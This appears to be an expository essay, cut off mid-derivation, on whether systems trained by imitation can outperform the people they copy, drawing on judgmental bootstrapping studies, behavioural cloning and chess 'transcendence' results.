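# Can reasoning learned by imitation make fewer errors than the people imitated?

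## How a copy could make fewer mistakes than the people it copies

Imitation learning trains a computer system to reproduce what people did or wrote, with no separate signal for whether they were right. Engineers use it to teach robots to fold laundry and image classifiers to grade photographs of diseased eyes, and it is the first stage in making a language model. The people whose behaviour the system copies are its demonstrators. There is an argument that a copy can learn how its demonstrators reason without learning most of their mistakes, and so become more reliable than they are, even though a faithful copy should make the same mistakes at the same rate.

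*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, to autocomplete. A neural network takes in a text one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the network so that, in similar contexts, it gives a higher probability to the word the writer chose. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the writer was right. To produce text, the finished model repeatedly draws a word from its probabilities and adds it to the text.

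A model that learns by imitation seems bound to make errors as often as the people it copies. Suppose that three in ten people drop a minus sign at the same line of a piece of algebra. The model predicts their texts best if it gives the dropped sign a probability of 30%, because a model that always expected the correct line would do badly on every text in which the writer slipped. A perfectly trained model that draws words in proportion to those probabilities will therefore drop the sign three times in ten. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter essay, rebuts a popular version of this worry, which it describes as the belief that the smartest people who wrote the training text limit how smart the model can get. That limit, the best writer's ability, is a good deal higher than the one in the algebra example, where the model does only as well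 as the average writer.

### Separating the method from the slips

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a system could learn general patterns of reasoning from people and then perform them "faster and with a lower error rate". The argument has four steps.

1. A person's answer combines a method with slips. A slip is an error in carrying out a method the person knows, such as a dropped minus sign. (Assumption.)
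2. The method recurs from example to example, and the slips mostly do not. (Assumption, true of some kinds of error and false of others.)
3. A learner that sees enough examples can therefore acquire the method and give the slips little weight. (Experiments support this for random errors in simple tasks. For reasoning it is an assumption.)
4. A machine then runs the method without fatigue and at higher speed, and so errs less often than its demonstrators. (Machines do not tire. That fewer errors follow is an assumption.)

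Linguists have long debated a distinction similar to the one between method and slips. They call what a speaker knows of a language competence, and what the speaker actually says or writes performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports an argument by Dupre that, if the gap between the two is large, linguists may learn little about competence from a model trained to mimic performance. The same worry applies to reasoning. Limited memory, haste and habit affect written work and can leave patterns as regular as the method itself, and a learner has no labels showing which patterns to keep.

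Still, some human error does look like noise. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used eye photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Different doctors agreed on a grade 55.4% of the time. Doctors who saw the same image again later agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time, and these changes can hardly all be systematic. But doctors agreed with themselves more often than with one another, which suggests that part of the difference between them is stable, and a copy could learn that part too.

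Guan and colleagues also tested directly whether errors in the training labels can have little effect on what a network learns. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this only once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues likewise found that networks generalize well when wrong labels vastly outnumber right ones.

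Simple arithmetic explains much of this. When 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on nine digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels, while the right one gets 20% and is still the most common. At 90% wrong, every digit would get 10% and there would be nothing left to learn. Guan and colleagues likewise limit their claim to teachers whose errors are random. The result also depends on counting only the network's top choice, as their error rates do. A network that had learned the proportions of the half-corrupted labels exactly, and drew its answers from those proportions, would be wrong about half the time.

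Copying people does not always make a machine faster than they are. Georgia Tech's *Smarter, Faster, and More Human* (2026) describes robots trained on human demonstrations as limited to the pace of the people who taught them, until researchers built a tool that let them run the skill faster. Text, unlike motion, does not record pace. A finished proof does not show whether its author took a minute or a month, so a model that learns from it need not work at the author's pace. But Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that people craft much of the internet's text over hours or days, while a model must predict each word of it in a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps. With less room to think per word, even a model that never tires can make errors its demonstrators never made.

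### Independent and shared errors

How much of people's error a copy can avoid depends on how the errors are spread and on how the copy picks an answer from its learned probabilities. The sampling temperature, $T$, controls how it picks. At $T = 1$, the copy gives each answer with its learned probability. Near $T = 0$, it almost always gives the most likely answer. In general, an answer with learned probability $p$ is given with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so lowering $T$ makes common answers more likely relative to rarer ones.

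In an invented example, a model learns exactly how often people give each answer to two questions. On question A, 40% of people answer correctly and 10% give each of six different wrong answers. On question B, 30% answer correctly, 50% commit the same fallacy, and 10% give each of two other wrong answers.

| Who answers | Right on A | Right on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person picked at random | 40% | 30% | 35% |
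| The copy at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| The copy at temperature 0.5 | 73% | 25% | 49% |
| The copy giving the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The errors on question A are independent. They differ from person to person or from occasion to occasion, so no single error is common enough to win. On question B, half of the people share one error, so the rule that removed the errors on question A gives that error every time. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer among several people or several runs of a model, has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and the same weakness.

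The average in the last column depends on the mix of questions. A copy that always gives the most common answer beats a randomly chosen person only if more than a third of the test resembles question A. If every question is like question B, where the most common answer is wrong, the copy scores zero. Its 50% average is also lower than the score of a demonstrator who gets both questions right. Later literature uses the term "transcendence" for beating the best demonstrator by imitation alone, which is a stricter test than beating the average demonstrator.

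A network that learns from examples can make fewer errors than people or repeat their shared errors just as often, depending on which answers it is given to copy. Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* reports an experiment in which 25 people learned a made-up language whose words corresponded to dots. People often assumed that each word stood for one dot, although many phrases broke that pattern, and they answered about 81% of the questions correctly. The researchers' network reached 100% at its best. When the researchers gave a network examples of the human mistake, it made that mistake as often as the people did.

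### Five mechanisms and four grades of "superhuman"

Removing noise is only one way a copy can outperform the people it imitates. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute derives five mechanisms from a simple model in which people observe parts of the world and write down answers, and a computer learns to predict what they write.

The first mechanism, which is behind question A, is noise. People answer inconsistently, and the error of their averaged answer is never larger than the average error of their individual answers. The second mechanism is specialization. Hydrologists write about water and entomologists about bugs, so a model that predicts the typical text on each subject sounds like a specialist in both. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologist. The benefit disappears if people write outside their expertise.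 Cunningham conjectures that a computer trained on two people's guesses about everything would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the subjects that person knew.

The third mechanism, interpolation, combines what different people know. Suppose there are three hidden numbers, 5, 2 and 1. One person learns that they add up to 8, and that subtracting the second number instead of adding it gives 4. The difference between these results is twice the second number, so that number is 2. Another person also learns that the total is 8, and that subtracting the third number instead of adding it gives 6, so the third number is 1. Neither person can work out the first number minus the other two. A computer trained on both sets of answers has enough information to calculate that the first number is 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, and that the answer is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The improvement here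 comes from combining the two people's knowledge, not from removing their slips.

The fourth mechanism is that a computer may extrapolate from better prior assumptions than people do. For example, it might find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham knew of no clear case of this in a language model. The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognize a persuasive text or a pretty picture without being able to make one, and a system that has learned their judgments can search for whatever they would rate highly. Training a model on people's ratings of its output exploits this gap, but it isn't strictly imitation, because the ratings are a separate signal of quality.

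Cunningham separates four grades of the claim that a machine has beaten "humans." Each requires the machine's error, $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, to be no larger than a different measure of human error. Here $a$ is the correct answer to a question, $\bar a$ is the machine's answer, $\hat a_i$ is the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people, and $E$ is the average over all questions. The last column calculates each measure for two people and two questions whose correct answers are 10 and 20. One person answers 7 and 21, and the other answers 12 and 26.

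| Grade | The machine's error is at most | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average error of individual people | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 12.5 |
| Medium | the error of people's averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 6.25 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 5 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 2.5 |

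Medium and strong have no fixed order. In the example, the better person beats the average of the two answers, but if two people guess 8 and 12 when the truth is 10, their average is exactly right and each person is off by 2. Cunningham holds that imitation can easily reach the first three grades by cutting noise and combining expertise, but that the super-strong grade needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. That requirement seems slightly too strict for numerical answers, since the average of 10 also beats the closest guess. With a thousand people, though, somebody will be nearly right by luck on almost every question, so the average will rarely beat the closest guess. When people choose from a list, a vote can at most match the best person on that question, because the most common answer is always one that somebody gave.

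In October 2023 Cunningham called the evidence for superhuman performance unclear. Many benchmarks used human labels as the truth, so a machine would have lost marks for being right where the labellers were wrong. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best computer score he found was 84%, compared with 90% for a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Studies of persuasive writing had found that machines were about as persuasive as the average person.

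That verdict is now out of date, and researchers could easily get round one of the obstacles behind it by testing against outcomes instead of labels. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested whether models and human experts could pick which of two versions of a research abstract reported the real finding. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and the experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Models with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. The comparison is with the average expert, so it supports the weak grade and leaves the others open. It is also little evidence about slips, because a model that has read far more neuroscience than any neuroscientist could score higher through knowledge alone.

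### What a predictor might have inside

Bowman gives two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound. The first, again, is that the system has read more than a person. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the system's own attempts are scored and the better-scoring ones become more likely. Developers often add it after pretraining, and people can then reward behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Bowman likens this to the methods behind superhuman play at Go. If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, as proof that a system trained on human data can surpass the people it learned from. Bowman's comparison weakens that evidence, because AlphaGo learned from a signal for winning as well as from human games.

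Yudkowsky gives another argument that imitation need not be limited to the ability of the people imitated, and it doesn't depend on reward. He argues that a model learns to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. Someone who can foresee a friend's mistakes could act them out on stage without being equally mistaken offstage. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and then write down the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it.

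Much of what people write records things they did not make up and may not understand. *Is GPT-N Bounded by Human Capacities? No.* suggests thinking of internet text as "written by the entire universe", with people as the part that types. If Anyone Builds It uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who noted the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind it. The more of that law a model learned, the better it would predict his journal. The wording of the prompt would then matter a great deal. Cunningham observes that a model with a better theory of astronomy than the people it imitates should still answer "where will Venus be?" with the human theory, and use its own only when completing the sentence "Venus was observed to be".

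Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the difficulty of a training task is little evidence of how well any actual network performs it. One accused him of moving from a true claim, that the training task is prediction, to an unproven one about what the trained models are. The objection seems right, but it doesn't rescue the claim that human text must impose a ceiling, because the task keeps rewarding improvement past human level. That reward doesn't establish the error rate of any given model. *If Anyone Builds It* conceded in early 2025 that the language models of the time were "not quite there yet", and cited models that were trained on orbits but failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the related point that human brains also predict their next sensation, and nobody takes that to settle how people think.

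One hypothesis, from the discussion forum LessWrong, is that in the limit of very large models and data, the simplest way for a network to represent text from millions of error-prone writers might be to store a single idealized reasoner plus a memorized list of deviations. These deviations are the biases, gaps and limits of particular groups of people, and removing them would leave the good reasoner. If true, this would provide almost all the support that the argument about slips needs. The proposal's author called it speculative and based it on a loose analogy with a somewhat less speculative idea about networks that have more parameters than they need to fit their data. According to that idea, such a network stores the simplest clean rule and, separately, a lookup table for the wrong labels.

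In the discussion under the post, the same author allowed that the pieces might not be so easy to separate. Some knowledge might be reachable only under particular prompts, such as text that sounds like a member of the group that holds it. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?*, a follow-up written with Joar Skalse, lists rival designs and what each would allow. If the network keeps a separate model of each kind of writer, it can only blend them, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) yields a slightly different human. If it first estimates what kind of person is writing and then switches on that person's knowledge and abilities, it suppresses the rest, which makes it hard to combine the parts into a superhuman. But if it reasons in general terms about what a writer knows and believes, further training might set it to play a writer who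 knows everything and plans well. By its own account, the follow-up rests on less than an hour's thought. It offers no experiment to choose between the designs, though they predict different behaviour that could be measured.

Each of the eight cases that follow therefore faces the same four questions:

1. Whose error rate did the copy beat? It might be that of the average demonstrator, the pooled group, the best individual, or people who were never demonstrators at all.
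2. Which errors disappeared? A fall in independent slips supports the argument in a way that a fall in gaps of knowledge does not, and shared fallacies may survive or grow.
3. Did imitation alone do it? Lowering the temperature keeps the training purely imitative. Scoring answers, or keeping only the correct demonstrations, brings in a judge.
4. Did the skill carry over to new problems? A copy that has stored good answers can look, on familiar questions, exactly like one that has learned the method.

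## Statistical copies of clinicians and pilots

Psychologists were building statistical copies of human judges long before language models existed. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* recounts that Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested in 1923 that a linear formula could reveal "what is on the corn judge's mind". The procedure has hardly changed since. A researcher shows an expert many cases, each described by the same few numerical measures, and records the expert's verdicts. Linear regression then finds the weighted sum of those measures that best matches the verdicts, and the resulting formula can judge new cases in the expert's place.

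Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. It is imitation learning in the strict sense, because the regression never uses the true answers. The method is simple enough that one equation gives the exact condition under which the copy beats the person.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested such formulas on a psychiatric diagnosis. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory results, with 11 scores per patient, from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every patient from these scores, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each score.

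Goldberg expected the formulas to outperform the clinicians because boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead a clinician to judge the same scores differently on different days, while a formula is consistent. But a clinician might notice patterns that no weighted sum can express. Meehl had chosen this diagnosis because clinicians believed it depended on such patterns, so the task looked hard for a linear copy.

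Goldberg measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses. It is 0 when the ratings are unrelated to the diagnoses and rises towards 1 as the match improves.

| Who or what rated the patients | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the true diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
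| Copy of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical copy | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Dawes repeats these validities for the typical psychologist, the typical copy and the best formula. The copies' advantage is consistent but small. The typical copy closes only a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist and the best formula. Of the 29 copies, 25 beat the psychologist they were based on (Dawes later put the number at 26), and none lost by more than a trivial margin.

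The typical copy was less accurate than both the psychologists' pooled rating and the best psychologist, so it reaches only the weak grade of superhuman performance. The best copy was more accurate than the best psychologist, but nobody could have identified it without knowing the true diagnoses. Goldberg tried to identify the best judge from the ratings alone and failed. Judges whose ratings a formula could predict closely were no more accurate than the others, and agreement with the rest of the panel did not reliably indicate accuracy.

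Goldberg also built each copy from half of the patients and tested it on the other half, and 86% of the comparisons still favoured the copy. When he built the copies from only a tenth of the patients, about 86 people, the figure was 72%. The formulas therefore did more than fit the patients they were built from. But the new patients came from the same seven institutions and were described by the same 11 scores, so the test does not show that the formulas would work on a different kind of problem. Results also varied by institution. At one clinic, all 29 copies beat their psychologists, but at another, the typical validity was 0.20 for the psychologists and 0.13 for their copies.

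### The equation behind the result

The lens model equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts. It starts from two linear formulas that use the same facts about each case. One predicts the true outcome and the other predicts the judge's verdict. The judge's validity, $r_a$, is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them. It measures how predictable the world is from these facts.
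- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the formula fitted to them. It equals 1 if the judge follows a weighted sum exactly, every time.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how close the judge's weighting is to the best one.
- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, that is, between the part of the outcome and the part of the verdict that the formulas fail to predict. It is positive if the judge departs from the weighted sum in the right direction, for example by noticing that two scores together mean something that neither means alone.

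Replacing the judge with the copy sets $R_s$ to 1. The second term vanishes, because the copy never departs from its own formula, and the copy's validity is $G\,R_e$. The gain from copying is therefore $G\,R_e - r_a$, which can be written as

$$G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first part is what the judge loses through inconsistency, and the second is the valid judgment that the formula misses.

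Suppose $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.6$ and $R_s = 0.8$. If $C = 0$, the judge's validity is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, and the copy's is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 in $C$ adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 to the judge's validity. The judge's validity equals the copy's when $C$ is 0.2 and exceeds it when $C$ is higher.

Goldberg reports that, for the 29 psychologists, $G$ averaged 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. With these values, inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's validity by about 0.07, while valid judgment that the weighted sum missed raised it by a little under 0.05. The copy's small advantage is the difference between these two effects.

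The same calculation explains why copying the panel's average rating did not help. Averaging 29 people had already removed most of their independent errors, raising $R_s$ to 0.89. The remaining inconsistency lowered accuracy by less than 0.04, while the judgment that the formula missed added about 0.05, so the copy was slightly less accurate than the average itself. In this task, pooling and copying removed much the same errors, but pooling worked better. It also took far more work, since every psychologist had to rate every patient.

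The equation also separates two kinds of error. Slips lower $R_s$, and the copy removes them. A mistaken method, such as giving too much weight to a score that means little, lowers $G$, and the copy reproduces it in full. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the formula built from their judgments will contain it too.

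A rule that a psychologist applies consistently can lower $R_s$, just as slips do. A psychologist who always applied a superstition about some combination of scores would depart from the weighted sum, and the copy would drop the superstition along with the effects of tiredness. Goldberg's comparison did not use repeated ratings of the same patient, which would have distinguished consistent rules from slips. The copies' advantage may therefore come partly from simplifying the psychologists' methods and only partly from applying them more consistently.

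### Where copying helps and where it does not

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the terms of the equation from 78 papers covering 259 task environments, from laboratory puzzles to professional forecasts. The average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their copies. On average, judges weighted the facts well ($G$ = 0.81), but they did not follow their own weighting perfectly ($R_s$ = 0.80) and showed little valid judgment outside it ($C$ = 0.05). The copies had higher average validity than the judges in every category of task and judge examined in the paper.

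Copying helped novices most, raising their validity by 0.11, compared with 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. The experts had a much higher $C$ than the novices, 0.17 against 0.03, which suggests that expertise lay partly in judgments that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Gains were also smaller when people had to find or estimate the relevant facts themselves, and when the facts overlapped so that one could substitute for another.

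These averages probably overstate how well the copies would replace working professionals. Four-fifths of the environments came from laboratories, where the experimenters had often designed the task so that a linear formula would miss nothing. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the copies' validity from the equation and did not test them on new cases. They note that only such a test can establish how good a copy is.

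Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, kept closer to real working conditions by excluding studies in which the judges received feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that professionals rarely get either. That left 35 studies and 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. They count 42 tasks as wins for the copies in the text, but the results they list for each task, rounded to two decimal places, show 35 wins, 6 ties and 11 losses.

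Copies fell furthest short of the people they imitated when estimating a patient's intelligence from responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Copies of clinicians did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 and 0.17, and copies of students did worse than the students by 0.19. Copies also did worse than agency managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, polygraph examiners judging who was lying, and doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Copies of weather forecasters did exactly as well as the forecasters on all four temperature and rainfall tasks. The largest gains were in predicting scores on an attitude scale, where copies of students did better than the students by 0.67 and 0.73. Copies of students who guessed runners' marathon times did better than the students by between 0.16 and 0.24.

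Copying did not help in one task where the experts had no sound method. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. The features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression on the actual survival times set the weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the gain from copying the pathologists as −0.01, so a model of how the doctors combined the features predicted survival no better than the doctors did.

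Whether experts gain less than novices is unsettled. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, using a smaller set of 44 tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17). The corrected figures estimate the gain under perfect measurement, so the uncorrected ones better indicate what an employer would gain by replacing its staff with formulas. Only one study in their collection, on weather forecasts, had novices and experts do the same tasks.

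Even the best-known counterexample depended on how the data were scaled. According to Dawes, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their copies 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own copy. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the copies beat their officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, but a weighted sum of the rescaled ratios could express them better. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than either the officers or their copies.

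### Random weights do about as well

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew his explanation of why a statistical copy can beat the judge it imitates. He had argued in 1971 that the judge follows valid principles but follows them poorly, and that the formula recovers the principles without the noise. He changed his mind after testing this claim against a formula that contained no judge's weights.

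For the test, Dawes and his colleagues put all the facts about each case on a common scale, arranged so that a higher value should always predict a higher outcome. They then made 10,000 formulas for each task, drawing the size of each weight at random, and averaged the formulas' validities. They also tried a formula that gave every fact the same weight. Dawes lists the results for five studies.

| Task | Judge | Copy | Random weights | Equal weights |
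|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas beat the judges in four of the tasks and tied in the fifth. They beat the copies in three tasks, once by only 0.01, and lost to them in two. Equal weights beat the copies in all five tasks, so treating all the facts alike worked better there than weighting them as the judges did.

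Random weights do so well because the exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated facts measured on the same scale, the formula $X + 2Y$ gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$, and $2X + Y$ does the reverse, yet their predictions have a correlation of 0.80. Any sensible set of weights is therefore likely to come close to the best one. A judge's weights are sensible, so the copy does well, as does almost any other formula with the same signs.

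This is a serious objection to reading Goldberg's result as evidence that a copy learns its demonstrator's method. On the psychiatric diagnoses, the psychologists' weights scored only 0.01 higher than random ones. Most of the copies' gain there seems to come from being consistent and linear, which a formula can be without imitating anyone.

The objection is limited because the random formulas were random only in the size of their weights. People had chosen which facts to include and the sign of each weight, which determines whether a fact raises or lowers the prediction. If the signs had been random too, the formulas would have had an average validity of zero, because flipping every sign in a formula turns a good prediction into an equally bad one. A copy gets its signs from the judge's verdicts. So the copies probably did learn part of the judges' method, at least the signs, and in the ellipse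 task they seem to have learned something about the size of the weights as well. In 1972 Dawes wrote only that the gain "may" come from linear formulas in general, because he was not quite ready to abandon the idea that a model could distil the essence of an expert's skill.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. The more useful lesson for the argument about slips is that a copy must outperform both the demonstrator and an equally consistent model that never saw the demonstrations before we can conclude that it learned the demonstrator's method.

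### Smoothing guesses about the weather

A recent experiment suggests the same. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half worked unaided, and the others could first look at the temperature curve of a large American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city, without using the true temperatures, and compared the curve's errors with the person's.

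The copies were slightly more accurate than the people they imitated. They reduced the average error by 0.75°F from 16.1°F for people working unaided, and by 0.63°F from 12.7°F for people who had seen an American city's curve, or about 5% in both cases. Seeing that city's curve had reduced the error by 3.4°F. The copies helped most with southern cities, where people's guesses were worst, and had no clear effect for cities in the United States.

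Hardy and colleagues also tried a much cruder copy, which replaced each month's estimate with the average of the person's estimates for the months before and after. It had similar effects, which suggests that the benefit came from smoothing out jumps between neighbouring months. Smoothing requires no knowledge of how anyone reasons about climate, and it cannot correct a mistaken method. If someone forgets that July is winter in Sydney, both their estimates and the smoothed copy will have the seasons reversed.

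This experiment is a weaker test of carry-over than Goldberg's, because each curve covered the same 12 months that the person had estimated. The participants were also not experts. But the experiment had a large sample and a preregistered analysis plan, and it shows that copies of individual people still remove some of their errors, though the errors removed were a small part of people's total error in this task.

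### From single judgments to flying an aircraft

Behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning for control, records what people do in each situation and trains a program to do the same. When the program copies a pilot, each action changes the situation it faces next, unlike a diagnosis, which does not change the next patient. One mistake can therefore lead the program into a situation that no demonstration covered.

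In 1990 Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie recorded the actions of people learning to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. A program worked out rules from these records, and the rules balanced the pole more consistently than the people had. Researchers came to call this the clean-up effect.

Two years later Claude Sammut, Michie and two colleagues reported a harder test in *Learning to Fly*. Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from take-off to landing. The program divided the flight into stages and built a decision tree for each control in each stage. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The program learned from each pilot separately because their styles differed. The resulting autopilot could fly the whole route smoothly.

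Sammut and his colleagues had a plausible explanation for the smoothness. The pilots' records contained many stray actions, such as corrections needed only because a pilot's attention had wandered. The learning program prunes its decision trees, cutting off branches that too few examples support. Stray actions seldom recur in the same situation, so pruning removes them and leaves the habits. This example is closer to the argument about slips than Goldberg's linear formulas are, because a decision tree can represent a method with conditions and exceptions. Pruning would not have removed a bad habit that a pilot repeated on every flight.

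However, when Ivan Bratko, Tanja Urbančič and Sammut reviewed the field later in the 1990s, they found that the early clones often failed when the task changed even slightly. The clones reacted to each situation as it came and lacked the subgoals that people use to organize a manoeuvre. Flying a familiar route more smoothly than the pilot is therefore weak evidence that a clone has learned how the pilot flies.

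The clean-up effect also does not make a clone faster than its demonstrators. In a study presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a robot finished a task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than with behavioural cloning. But the method inferred a reward, a score for how well the robot was doing, from the demonstrations, so the robot could improve by raising that score and not only by imitating its demonstrators more closely.

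## Chess programs trained on weak players' games

The chess site Lichess gives every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Researchers can therefore test imitation strictly by discarding every game that involves anyone rated above 1000, training a program on the rest, and measuring whether its rating exceeds 1000. If it does, the program plays better than everyone it imitated. Goldberg, by contrast, could identify a formula that beat the best psychologist only by looking up the true diagnoses.

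Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Transcendence* and introduced the term "transcendence" for passing it. Before training any models, they worked out mathematically when transcendence is possible.

### When a copy can beat its best demonstrator

Suppose that $k$ experts answer questions, and that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. In chess, the question is a position, the answer is a move, and each expert is one player. For each question in the training data, one expert gives the answer, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it, so it ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities:

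$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, for example by the chance of winning after the move. The learner never sees it. $R(f)$ is the average reward, over the test questions, of answers drawn from $f$. Transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Cunningham's strong grade, with reward in place of error.

The first proposition is that a copy drawing its answers at temperature 1 can never do this. Its average reward is just the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

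$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the right move 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a model trained on their games finds it 40% of the time. This assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If people mostly answered questions they knew something about, the learned average would give more weight to the better-informed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might then outperform every expert even at temperature 1.

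The second proposition concerns lower temperatures. If a copy that always gives its most likely answer would beat the best expert, then there is some temperature at or below which the copy beats the best expert too, and the reverse also holds. The proof is that, as the temperature approaches zero, the copy's reward approaches that of the most likely answer. (Their formula for temperature exponentiates $p/T$ and does not use the power $p^{1/T}$, but the limit is the same.)

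Low temperature acts as a majority vote because it picks the move with the most support across all the players. Each player's vote is split among moves according to how often they would play them, so the winning move need not be anyone's favourite. Suppose two players each choose the right move 45% of the time. The first blunders with a rook the remaining 55% of the time, and the second blunders with a bishop. On average, the right move gets 45% and each blunder 27.5%, so a model that copies both players at low temperature always chooses the right move, even though each player usually blunders.

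The remaining two propositions describe experts for whom the vote is sure to work. In the third, a single expert knows the best answer but, with probability $\rho$, picks at random from all possible answers. If there are 30 moves, one of them best, and $\rho$ is 0.9, the expert plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A copy at low temperature always plays the best move. The arithmetic is the same as for the handwritten digits with corrupted labels, and it shows that a copy can transcend a single person without combining the choices of several people.

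In the fourth proposition, each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random in all the others. If $f^*$ stands for the perfect expert and $|\mathcal Y|$ for the number of possible answers, the copy learns

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal Y|}+\frac{1}{k}f^*(y\mid x)$$

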